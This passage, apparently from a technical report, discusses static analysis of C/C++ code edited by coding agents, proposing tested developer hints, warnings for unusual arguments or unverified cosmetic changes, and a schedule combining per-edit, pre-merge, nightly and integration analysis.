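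Developers could also suggest facts to the analyser while they write the code. The analyser could test these suggestions instead of assuming they are true. For example, it could use a suggested limit of 100 as a widening threshold and check whether the loop stays within it. A wrong suggestion might make the analysis slower or less precise, but it could not make the analyser miss an error. Agents could therefore supply many suggestions without anyone having to review them.

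Another proposal, which would help with the table lookup, is for the analyser to warn when an argument lies far outside the range of earlier calls, even without proof of an error. In module C, it would then flag a call with 12 after a history of 0 to 9, even if the framework had already widened the contract. The group also suggested a warning when a developer intends only a cosmetic change but the analyser cannot show that the old and new versions behave the same. That would be useful when an agent tidies up code that already has a proof.

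No one knows whether people would find these warnings helpful. The group concluded that testing this would probably require user studies, and that few researchers have experience with both user studies and sound analysis.

### Combining early and late checks

The evidence supports using early and late analysis together. A practical schedule for a C or C++ product could look like this:

| When | What to run | Why |
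|---|---|---|
| After each edit | analysis of the changed module, with the current contracts enforced | the agent gets alarms next to its own change |
| Before merging a wider contract | analysis of all modules that relied on the old one, using the merged code | this finds errors that the edit causes elsewhere |
| Every night | analysis of all modules from scratch until the contracts stop changing | this removes outdated results and lost precision |
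| As often as running time allows, and before every release | integration analysis with all tasks and the product's real configuration | this finds data races and false assumptions |

Bosch already uses the module analysis and recommends a regular full run. Astrée found real data races in an integrated brake controller. The check before merging follows from how contracts work, but no study has measured how many errors it would catch or how much it would delay agents.

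The right balance between relying on contracts and rerunning integration analysis depends on the size of the system. Integration analysis of Bosch's braking system took 41 seconds, so a team could run it after every merge and would rarely rely on an outdated contract for long. For the system that took more than three days, the team would depend mainly on contracts between integration runs and should be much stricter about who may change them.
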